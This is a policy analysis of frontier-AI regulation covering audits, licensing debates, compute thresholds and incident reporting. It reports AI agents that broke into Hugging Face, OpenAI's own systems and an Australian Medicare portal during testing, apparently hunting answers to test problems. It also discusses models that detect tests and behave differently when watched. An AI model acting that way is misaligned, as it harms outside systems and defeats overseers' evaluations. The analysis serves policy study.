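OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

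The ban on publishing results about internal-only models seems a more serious limit than the lack of Slack access. The models in the summer's incidents were unreleased, so Transluce could not tell the public about a repeat of the same problem. It will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can choose whether to act on them. Mowshowitz considers the four assessors credible and the work valuable, but he thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

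OpenAI's four projects also focus on whether models misbehave and whether the company would catch them, which is one of the four risks that Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover. A good result from these pilots would not show that OpenAI is well protected against theft or that ChatGPT does not harm lonely teenagers.

### A bad plan, honestly followed

A company can disclose its safety framework and pass an outside audit even if the framework is weak. Suppose it publishes a promise to spend one afternoon testing each model for hacking ability and then release the model whatever the result. If the company does this, an auditor will find all its claims true. California's SB 53 has this gap because developers define their own thresholds.

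Supporters of disclosure reply that publication leads to better standards. Once several companies have published their plans, anyone can see if one tests for an afternoon while its competitors test for a month. Customers and insurers can ask why, and legislators can make the better practice a legal minimum. Comparing companies with the best practice in the industry, as Brundage and colleagues propose, would expose inadequate testing at one company even before a law did, but it would not help if every company tested for only an afternoon.

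Some evidence supports the first step of this process. NPR reported that, within two weeks of publication, METR's findings on AI-accelerated research at Anthropic had led people in the field to call for new rules on AI that builds more powerful AI. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded assessments and that it hopes its pilot will help establish them. Both examples also show the risk of leaving this process to companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that would help a legislator draft a rule on AI-accelerated research, and OpenAI is helping to write the standard by which others will judge its openness.

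A government could deal with the first problem by giving a regulator the unredacted reports, which Brundage and colleagues recommend in some cases. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence, according to EconoTimes. The harder problem is that a phase of learning could continue indefinitely, since there will always be more to learn about next year's models. A disclosure law could set a date by which the regulator must propose a minimum standard or explain publicly why it still cannot.

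## The view that frontier AI needs no special mandates

Some people who reject the joint statements' recommendations think AI is an ordinary technology whose risks society can absorb. Others take the risks seriously but doubt that a government could run a licensing scheme well, or fear that it would let a few large companies dominate the industry. Still others think existing law or voluntary promises are enough. Few oppose every duty on developers, and some critics of licensing support mandatory incident reporting.

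### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). Factory owners gained little productivity from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, until they redesigned their factories around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give regulators time to write rules for each use.

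Narayanan and Kapoor approve of how American officials handled self-driving cars. Several regulators set standards, gathered evidence and could revoke a company's licence. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious competitor, Waymo. That licence was for using AI on public roads, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor oppose requiring one to build or distribute a powerful general-purpose model.

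Slow adoption doesn't protect against criminals, who can use a new model the day it comes out. For misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor argue instead that a request usually doesn't show whether its purpose is harmful. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief after passwords, so the model's developer ends up blocking too many requests or too few. They argue that email filters, secure browsers and staff training work better than restricting the model, and also stop thieves who don't use AI. Against biological weapons, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials.

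Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach "resilience" and contrast it with "nonproliferation", which limits who can obtain powerful AI. Nonproliferation partly worked for nuclear weapons because they need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no such bottleneck for AI. In a May 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they write that the best models are at most a few months ahead of what the public can use. To gain more time, a government would also have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps the publication of research. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of restrictions where they would stop.

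They also point out that the US government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it. It controlled exports, proposed back doors for investigators and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Court rulings and executive action later undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

One reply is that regulators can set rules for both use and development. An article in Lawfare notes that aviation has both, with approval for new aircraft and separate rules for pilots, maintenance and passengers. A delay of a few months can also be valuable if software companies use it to fix the flaws that a new model can find. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, describing testing before release as a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare.

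Events since 2025 have weakened another part of their case. They expected a system that pursued its instructions too literally to fail in low-stakes tests, long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. OpenAI models did misbehave in a test, but they harmed another company, Hugging Face, by attacking it. Rules that apply only to AI used in a hospital or a car would not cover such a test.

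*AI as Normal Technology* also draws a broad conclusion from the slow spread of earlier inventions. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a response on the forum LessWrong, objects that a technology can have gradual effects at first and still turn out to be unlike any before it. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of the economic argument but thinks AI's risks are different, because AI develops abilities that even its developers did not foresee.

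Resilience also needs a capable government. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American record on resilience is "underwhelming", and that it requires many more people to act than nonproliferation does. Legislators would have to fund it, and thousands of schools, hospitals and power companies would have to improve their defences. Anyone who thinks the government is too clumsy to license a few AI companies should have similar doubts about its ability to build resilience. Supporters of licensing can reasonably ask for resilience measures as well, since better DNA screening is useful with or without licensing.

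The two authors support more of the joint statements' programme than their reputation suggests, including transparency requirements, incident reporting, audits and protection for whistleblowers. A review in the legal journal Jotwell says their argument does not apply to laws on current harms such as deepfakes.

### The 2026 incidents as engineering failures

Reuters reported in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* that LeCun considers the summer's incidents mainly engineering failures, and there are good reasons to agree with him. Better isolated test environments would have stopped the models, and security engineers already know a lot about isolating software. The attack on Hugging Face did not require a model that could overpower humanity, so someone who thought extinction very unlikely in May had no obvious reason to change their mind in September.

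But a weak test environment only explains how the models escaped, not why they tried to. They broke into another company to find answers to test problems. A more capable model with the same tendency would need a stronger barrier. The incidents are some evidence that training can produce models that cause harm while pursuing an ordinary goal, although they are little help in judging how bad the harm could get.

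Even if LeCun is entirely right, governments need not leave the problem to companies, because most safety law deals with engineering failures. Legislators require pressure valves on boilers, for example, even though they don't consider boilers a threat to humanity. LeCun's diagnosis counts against a ban on superintelligence, but it fits well with a legal standard for containing models during tests.

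### Disclosure and registration

Some of the most detailed objections come from people who want regulation to work. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) ask whether the technology and government staff exist to carry out four common proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Their co-authors include Bommasani and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who both worked on the California Report. In 2023, Cuéllar and Gillian Hadfield proposed a national registry of large AI models.

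Guha and colleagues argue that disclosure helps only when readers can understand the information, use it in a decision and rely on its accuracy. Disclosure seems inexpensive because companies do most of the work, but accuracy has been a problem for American food labels. Regulators had mostly stopped testing random samples of food by 1994, when a government watchdog concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry. Government agencies have also struggled to disclose their own use of AI. A 2020 presidential order told them to publish lists of their AI systems. At most half of the agencies known to use AI did so, and the border agency at first left out its facial recognition.

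A law on frontier AI would cover a handful of companies, so officials or auditors could check far more of what each one publishes.

A register can fail by listing the wrong models. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from smaller models, so a rule based on size may miss a small model that is dangerous. A model that was harmless when it was registered may become dangerous once someone fine-tunes it or connects it to other software. Companies also design products to stay just below a limit, as Nvidia did when it made slower chips that American export controls allowed.

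Governments might not enforce registration either. American law requires sponsors of clinical trials to record their results in a federal database, with penalties that can reach thousands of dollars a day. One study found that almost 55% of the trials it sampled broke the reporting rules, and officials avoided punishing anyone.

The best defence of registration is its modest purpose. If a hospital reports that an AI system gave dangerous advice, officials need to know which model was involved and who else uses it. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) recommend "lightweight registration" for this reason in their shorter policy brief, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*.

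### Licensing and auditing

Licensing requires a standard, and Guha and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a good one for a general-purpose model. Safety officials can design a crash test because they know how people crash cars, but the developer of a general-purpose model may not know most of its uses in advance. Developers also update their models often, and the regulator would have to decide which updates need a new licence. If it requires one too often, companies will put off fixing known faults.

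The FDA has faced both problems on a smaller scale. It had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, and it has begun to let manufacturers describe some future updates in their original application so they don't have to apply again for each one. An AI regulator could do the same, and could avoid the problem of unknown uses by testing for specific dangers, such as whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, whatever its developer built it for.

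Staffing is harder to fix. Fewer than 1% of people who completed a PhD in AI in 2022 went to work for the government, and a regulator needs experts to judge evidence of safety even when developers have to produce it.

Auditors also struggle with unclear standards. An instruction to check that a system "does not discriminate" can mean several incompatible things, and people who follow the same instruction may disagree. When health inspectors looked at identical conditions, they disagreed 60% of the time on whether to cite a major violation. New York City twice delayed enforcing a law that requires audits of hiring software, partly because so many people asked what the audits should contain.

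Companies can also use audits as advertising. HireVue, which sells hiring software, announced that it had passed a civil rights audit. According to Guha and colleagues, the company seems to have tightly limited what the auditors examined, and it let people read the result only if they signed a confidentiality agreement. Another hiring company, Pymetrics, released an auditing tool and then lobbied for the New York law.

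Guha and colleagues also describe remedies for the problems with auditing, which makes it the easiest of the four tools to defend. Health inspectors became more consistent after training and after reviewing one another's work. Environmental auditors told the truth more often when they were paid by the government instead of by the companies they inspected. The public board that oversees American financial auditors improved audit quality through its inspections, though it expected to find deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected in 2022. The 2023 brief recommends that governments oversee private AI auditors in a similar way.

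### Aiming at the wrong target

Guha and colleagues also object to all four tools on the grounds that a rule about AI may miss the real source of the danger. In 2023, MIT researchers reported that, within an hour, chatbots had given students with no scientific training the names of four possible pandemic pathogens and advice on how to obtain them. Guha and colleagues found much the same information on Wikipedia. They suggest investigating laboratories that might make dangerous DNA without screening their customers, since a terrorist would need such a laboratory wherever the instructions came from. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) similarly argues that policymakers should find out where a risk arises before they regulate "AI".

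The advice about laboratories is still good, but the comparison with Wikipedia is out of date because it used chatbots from 2023. By 2025, several developers could no longer rule out that their models would help a novice build a biological weapon. Unlike an encyclopedia, a chatbot can look at a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong. A government could therefore tighten laboratory rules and still have a reason to test models.

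### Who gains from a licence

OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the US Senate to license advanced AI in 2023. Guha and colleagues suggest that such requests may be motivated by "the risk of growing competition". The number of organisations lobbying on AI in the United States rose from 30 in 2017 to 158 in 2022. Research on licensed occupations suggests that licences can raise prices without improving quality, and that states are more likely to license health workers where doctors' groups spend money on politics. *AI Regulation Is Unsafe*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments tend to protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense, so they will manage AI badly even if the dangers are real.

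Licensing carries a risk of regulatory capture, but companies can influence a government that has no licensing scheme just as well. They can lobby against liability or write the voluntary standards themselves. The evidence on licensing is mixed. Some studies of health care, including one of early midwifery laws, found that licensing improved the service.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry about safety as well as prices. If most software depends on two or three licensed models, an attacker who finds a flaw in one can exploit it in all the software that uses it. They compare this with the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows. They also argue that outsiders would find fewer faults, because only the licensed companies' own researchers could study the best models in depth.

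Licensing could be especially hard on developers of open-weight models. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and withdraw the model if a regulator objects, but a developer that has published its weights can do neither. A licence that required both would in effect ban open release. That would affect independent researchers, who have learned much of what they know about large models from open ones, and users such as small hospitals, which may want a model they can run without sending patients' records to another company.

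However, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that promoting open models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend promoting open models cautiously and being ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect, but changing course would come too late for models already released. A rule could address this by delaying open release only for models above a specific danger threshold, and only until defenders have had time to prepare. The rule would not affect most open-weight developers, but it depends on tests that can identify dangerous models.

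### Laws already in force

On 9 October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. This is an argument against further mandates, but it relies on the notification rule and other duties the Act already imposes. There is a good case for enforcing a new law before adding to it, since companies need time to comply and regulators need time to learn where it fails.

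However, the Act may not cover companies' internal use of their models, where the summer's incidents happened. If OpenAI's test models fall under the Act's scientific research exemption, even perfect enforcement would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Virkkunen's claim could therefore be right only about models on sale.

The American version of this argument relies on existing agencies. Guha and colleagues list eight that already regulate AI in their own fields, from medical devices to home loans, and warn that a new AI agency would fight with them over jurisdiction. Bommasani and colleagues agree that existing powers may be enough for many of the problems that incident reports reveal. Yet none of the eight agencies oversees how a company tests an unreleased general-purpose model. Giving one of them that job would be a new mandate, even without a new agency.

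### The American case for voluntary commitments

The Trump administration prefers voluntary arrangements mainly because it wants American companies to stay ahead. According to a paper from the Hoover Institution, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework in which companies share frontier models with federal evaluators. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing. President Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft, saying he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI. In September six companies made further voluntary commitments in an accord with the White House.

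The argument against special mandates is strongest if other countries would not slow down. A licensing requirement that delayed American models by six months might then postpone the dangers only a little and leave China in the lead. Voluntary testing gives the government some information without that delay, and officials can change the arrangement quickly when the technology changes.

A company that keeps an expensive safety promise may lose business to one that breaks it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are not enthusiastic about AI licensing, list industries where competition drove safety down, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking. In each, companies could leave other people to pay for accidents, and the decline stopped once regulation made the companies pay for safety themselves. A mandatory rule can help a careful company by binding its competitors. This doesn't answer the worry about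 China, since an American law binds only companies that operate in the United States, but it is a good reason not to rely on promises among American companies. The administration itself seems drawn to mandates. According to the Hoover paper, it "has not fully escaped its own interventionist impulses".

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Much of this dispute is about facts. Researchers can measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and whether two auditors with the same records reach the same conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor treat catastrophic misalignment as a factual question too. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The 2% reflected uncertainty about the asteroid's path, which more measurements resolved. Similarly, research might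 show whether the risk from misaligned AI is zero.

Until then, they refuse to base policy on a probability. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, but AI catastrophe has no such record, and forecasters' guesses differ by orders of magnitude. This challenges the argument for delay that averages a high estimate and a low one. Supporters of delay can answer that a legislature has to choose anyway, and that leaving the law alone is a bet that the risk is small, even if no one states a probability.

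Other disagreements would remain even if everyone knew all the facts. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. By that principle, requiring a licence needs a stronger justification than subsidising cyberdefence, even if both would save the same number of lives. Someone else might give more weight to the people who would die in an attack, who never agreed to take the risk. Even if everyone accepted that licensing would prevent one disaster with 1,000 deaths every 20 years and would halve the United States' lead over China, they could still disagree about whether to do it.

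People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still reach similar policy conclusions. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* takes AI to be far more dangerous than Narayanan and Kapoor do, yet suggests that their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that if AI is that powerful, the West can't safely slow its own defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

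## Can governments identify and track the systems that matter?

Many people who oppose licensing frontier AI still support incident reporting. Even that modest rule requires a government to know which companies must report and to hear from them when something goes wrong. In 2026 everyone knew that OpenAI was a frontier developer, but it was much harder to find out what its systems were doing. One of its agents broke into an Australian government website that June, and the agency responsible for the site found out twelve weeks later.

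### What a government could watch

| What officials track | What they learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Who has enough hardware for a large training run | What the owner uses the chips for, and who rents them |
| Data centres | Where large-scale computing takes place | Whether the machines are training a model or answering customers' questions |
| Training runs | That a more capable model may be coming | What the model will be able to do, and later improvements to it |
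| Models | Which version a company is using or selling | Modified copies, and internal models if the rule covers only released ones |
| Developers | Whom to question, inspect or sue | Newcomers, and people who adapt someone else's model |
| Incidents | What has actually gone wrong | Anything that nobody notices or reports |

Counting chips gives governments the earliest warning of a dangerous AI system, but it is the weakest evidence of danger. A few companies make the chips, so officials can count them from sales records, at least inside their own borders. But the same 10,000 chips can train a model in March and run a chatbot in April, so the count doesn't show how they are being used. Incidents are much better evidence of danger, but governments learn of them later.

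A register of training runs falls between the two, because it shows that a company is building a large model before that model exists. California's SB 53 applies from about this point. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law covers any company that has "trained or initiated the training" of a model above the compute threshold.

### Estimating training compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. This gives a simple estimate:

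training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is 3.6 times the European threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of California's 10^26. The developer would have to notify the European Commission, but the model would not count as a frontier model in California. The model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach California's threshold with the same data.

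For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the parameters used. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token, the estimate for 15 trillion tokens is 4.5 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds. Counting the full trillion would give 9 × 10^25, which is twenty times too high.

It also covers only the main training run. Developers now do a lot of further training, in which the model attempts problems and the developer rewards good answers. An outsider who knows only the size of the model and its original data will miss this.

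A regulator can check the amount of computation a developer reports against its hardware. Suppose 10,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second and do useful work 40% of the time. In 104 days they would perform about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. If the developer ran them for that long but reported only 5 × 10^24, the report would account for about two weeks of use, and the regulator could ask what the chips did for the other three months.

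### How well compute predicts danger

Among models built with similar methods at about the same time, those trained with more compute are generally more capable. A high compute threshold also exempts most companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, reported in October that outside analysts thought only a few models had passed California's threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI.

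Fixed compute thresholds become less reliable as developers learn to build equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations this year would take 8 × 10^25 next year, so a new model could have it and still stay under California's threshold. The older model would remain above the threshold even if it had become mediocre. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* criticises fixed thresholds both for missing capable models and for covering mediocre ones.

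In 2025, DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's compute threshold, according to the Carnegie Endowment. But in tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, they were far easier to hijack or to talk out of their safety rules than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A model that is easy to hijack isn't necessarily capable of causing a catastrophe, but the tests show that regulators can't judge a model's safeguards by how much compute was used to train it.

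Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does when someone uses it. The 400-billion-parameter model needs roughly 8 × 10^11 operations to write one token, so a 500-token answer takes about 4 × 10^14. If the user lets the model reason for a million tokens first, it uses about 2,000 times as many operations and may solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong, though its training compute is still 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

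Distillation creates another gap. A developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", so the student gets some of the teacher's ability with far less compute. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also released several much smaller models trained on R1's output. By the formula, a student with 30 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of such answers needs only 1.8 × 10^23 operations, one two-hundredth of the compute in the earlier example. The student won't match its teacher at everything, but it might come close in the one area that worries a regulator. A law could add the teacher's compute to the student's total, but if the teacher belonged to another company, the student's developer might have no way to find out that figure.

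Open-weight models limit how long tracking the leading developers can help. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) estimates that the best open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed ones. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January, anyone might be able to download a model with a similar ability in April, and no register of developers would show who was running it. The gap could be longer or shorter for a particular danger, such as help with pathogens.

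Compute thresholds are still useful despite these weaknesses. The first model with a dangerous new ability will probably take a lot of compute to train, so a threshold has a good chance of catching it. Later models may reach the same ability with little compute, so a model below the threshold is not necessarily safe. A government can therefore use compute to decide which new models to examine first, which is also the use that experts in the thresholds survey preferred.

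Updating the threshold helps only up to a point. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must report every year on whether the law's definitions still fit, but only the legislature can change them, and the Reason Foundation doubts that the department can always persuade it to do so. Lowering the threshold each time training became more efficient would also bring more developers under the law, eventually including start-ups and universities.

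### Other places to draw the line

A capability threshold applies no matter how little a developer spent on training, but the developer can avoid it by testing the model badly. Suppose a model succeeds at a difficult hacking task 2% of the time. If the developer lets it try once, there is a 98% chance that it fails and the extra duties don't apply. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 87%. A law using this threshold would need to specify the number of attempts, the tools available to the model and who runs the test. It would also need a second measure for the period before training, when there is no model to test.

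Legislators can instead choose developers by size, measured by revenue. Revenue is easy to check because companies already keep accounts, and a developer cannot reduce it with a more efficient training method. California combines size with a compute threshold. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, a developer that reaches only the compute threshold must publish a high-level transparency report, while the largest developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

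A threshold based on revenue would miss a new laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors, trained a very powerful model and kept it for its own research, because the laboratory would have no revenue. A threshold based on spending would catch it. The laboratory might then try to move some of its spending to a partner, so the law would have to count the spending of related companies together.

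How a law combines its thresholds also matters. A company can avoid California's heaviest duties by staying below either the compute threshold or the revenue threshold. If passing either one were enough, the duties would be harder to avoid, but the law would also cover large companies that do little AI research and small ones that pose little danger. The EU leaves some room for judgement, because the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10^25 operations. This makes it harder to design a model around the rule, but a developer may not know in advance whether the rule applies.

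None of these choices would have made much difference to the best-known incidents of 2026, because OpenAI's revenue was above any plausible threshold and governments already knew where to find the company.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion that week. It did not know which model was responsible, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. On 21 July, OpenAI said that its pre-release models had caused the incident during a test of their hacking abilities, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reported.

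OpenAI had found out almost by chance. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) explains that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials, which Hugging Face had already cancelled because the attacker had used them.

Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier, according to a technical report that the company published on 26 August, described in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents, but on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. About a month before that, an internal team had noticed agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI conceded that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

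The delay mattered because on 19 July, after Hugging Face's announcement but before OpenAI's, agents also broke into some of OpenAI's internal systems. The agents reached other companies' customers too. Sabin reports that an unreleased research model mainly drove the Hugging Face intrusion. A register of models on sale would not have included that model.

Much less is public about what governments knew. On 23 July, Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI had declined to comment. California's attorney general began investigating OpenAI after the attack, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). By late August, Alabama's attorney general had sent the company a subpoena. California sued in November, alleging that poor security had made the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI responded that the case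 targets a problem that "every major AI lab" faces, according to *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026).

California's reporting system did not help because state officials concluded that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The duty to report generally begins when unauthorised access or loss of control leads to injury or damage (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*), but a model can break into another company without hurting anyone.

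SB 53's drafters also had a different kind of incident in mind from the one in July, when the harm happened before deployment. The law's text in AGORA describes incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's "post-deployment impacts", a phrase that also appears in the California Report by Bommasani and colleagues.

### The Medicare portal, June 2026

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved some non-public data. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The dates below come from the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on emails and text messages that the Australian government later gave to parliament.

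| Date (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal. | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach after reviewing old runs. | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can send Services Australia security tips. Nobody notices. | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox. | 84 |
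| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists. | 88 |
| 19 September | By this date, the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have heard about the breach. | 92 |

OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records or personal information. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reported that Anthony Albanese had complained about how long OpenAI took to tell the government. Albanese then described the breach in a speech at the United Nations. The incident may also have compromised three other government systems, according to the headline on Hollingworth's report (2026), *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*.

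Albanese had a point, since OpenAI waited at least 29 days after documenting the breach before it sent the email. But more than half of the 92 days passed before its security team had documented anything, and reporting deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident. If Australia had required a report within 15 days of discovery, OpenAI could have complied by reporting as late as 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did.

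The government was largely to blame for the last nine days. Its staff took a day and a half to notice the email and several more days to confirm the problem, and national cybersecurity officials heard about it only after that. OpenAI contributed to the delay by reporting a breach of a government system to a general inbox.

### What would have given governments earlier warning

The most important change would be to define an incident broadly enough to have included both break-ins. A developer should have to report when one of its agents gets into somebody else's computer without permission, even if nobody is hurt and the model is not on sale.

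OpenAI made a similar request in August, when it called on California to require monitoring for break-ins and access to confidential information while companies train and evaluate models. It had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites an expert who suspects such rules would also slow down competitors that cannot afford the extra security. That may be true, but the proposal does address the gap in the law.

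Monitoring would not have been enough in July, because OpenAI's staff had seen an alert from their existing tool and let the evaluation continue. A reporting rule should therefore depend on what the agent did, such as using the internet without permission, and not on whether the company considers it serious. Under such a rule, officials might have had a report by the end of May and another soon after 27 June, more than two weeks before Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

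An official who read that some agents had gone online during a test, and that staff saw no need to stop it, might well have filed the report and done nothing more. Reports from several companies would have been harder to ignore. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. If all three companies had been reporting to one office, someone there might have noticed a pattern before July.

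The main problem with the Medicare breach was finding it. OpenAI discovered it in a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A developer could instead keep its agents' records in a form that software can search, and check them every week for signs of unauthorised access. If OpenAI had done this and told the government within three days, Australia could have known by about 29 June.

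Someone also has to read the report, so each government needs a contact point that is staffed at all hours and known to developers. The same office could link the victim of an attack to the developer whose system carried it out. When Hugging Face discovered that an unknown AI system had attacked it, an official with the power to question every large developer could have asked each one to search its records for Hugging Face's name. Instead, Hugging Face and OpenAI investigated separately until OpenAI happened to get in touch.

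Too many reports could be as bad as too few. If one run in a million set off an alarm, a billion runs would produce 1,000 alerts. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, lists how to triage incident information among the choices that California faces. A sensible rule would require an immediate report when an agent gets into an outside system, and a monthly count of failed attempts.

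These measures still leave most of the evidence with the developer, which may miss an incident or choose not to report it. Victims are the obvious second source of evidence. Hugging Face spotted its intruder within days and recognised it as an AI agent, but Services Australia learned about its own from an OpenAI email. To learn of AI incidents early, a government would have to improve its monitoring of both AI companies and its own computers.

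## Can a developer show that a system is safe?

Governments use incident reports to learn what has already gone wrong, but a developer with the burden of proof must show in advance that serious harm is unlikely. The most direct way to try is to test the system many times and count the failures.

### What clean tests can prove

*What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, an essay on the evidence behind safety claims, imagines a charity whose AI agent can read donors' records and send emails. Suppose the charity runs 10,000 tests and the agent never leaks a donor's details. The tests directly show that nobody saw a leak in them and that the agent passed the test suite. They don't directly show that the agent will not leak in real use, or that it cannot leak. To say anything about real use, the charity also needs statistics and assumptions.

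If the agent leaks with probability *p* each time, the chance of seeing no leaks in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the leak rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 10,000 tests without a leak, the bound is 3/10,000, or 300 leaks per million uses. An agent that leaked that often would still have a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 10,000 tests. The true rate could be much lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that.

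A rate of 300 per million might be fine for badly worded thank-you letters, but not for instructions on making a weapon. To lower the bound to one per million, the charity would need 3 million trials without a leak. A single leak in 10,000 trials would raise the bound to about 470 per million.

The formula works only if the trials are independent and representative of real use. If the charity wrote 100 questions and reworded each one 100 times, it may have learned little more than it would from 100 trials, for which the bound is 3%. Tests based on what honest staff ask also don't represent what a thief would ask, since a thief can choose the most promising questions and keep trying. Even if each attempt had a 300-in-a-million chance of success, a thief who made 10,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

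### When a model recognises a test

Tests of an AI model are poor evidence of how it behaves in real use if the model can detect that it is being tested, just as a visible speed camera is poor evidence of how fast people drive elsewhere. Suppose the charity's agent leaks in 1% of real uses but never when it detects a test. If it detects every test, a billion clean trials would give an upper bound of three leaks per billion uses, when the real rate is ten million per billion, and more trials of the same kind would not correct the error.

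If the agent mistakes a tenth of the tests for real use, and behaves in those as it normally would, only 1,000 of the 10,000 tests are informative, and the bound rises to 3,000 per million. In general, the bound is 3/(*u* × *n*), where *n* is the number of tests and *u* is the share that the agent takes for real use. Developers can't easily measure *u*, because the agent might recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

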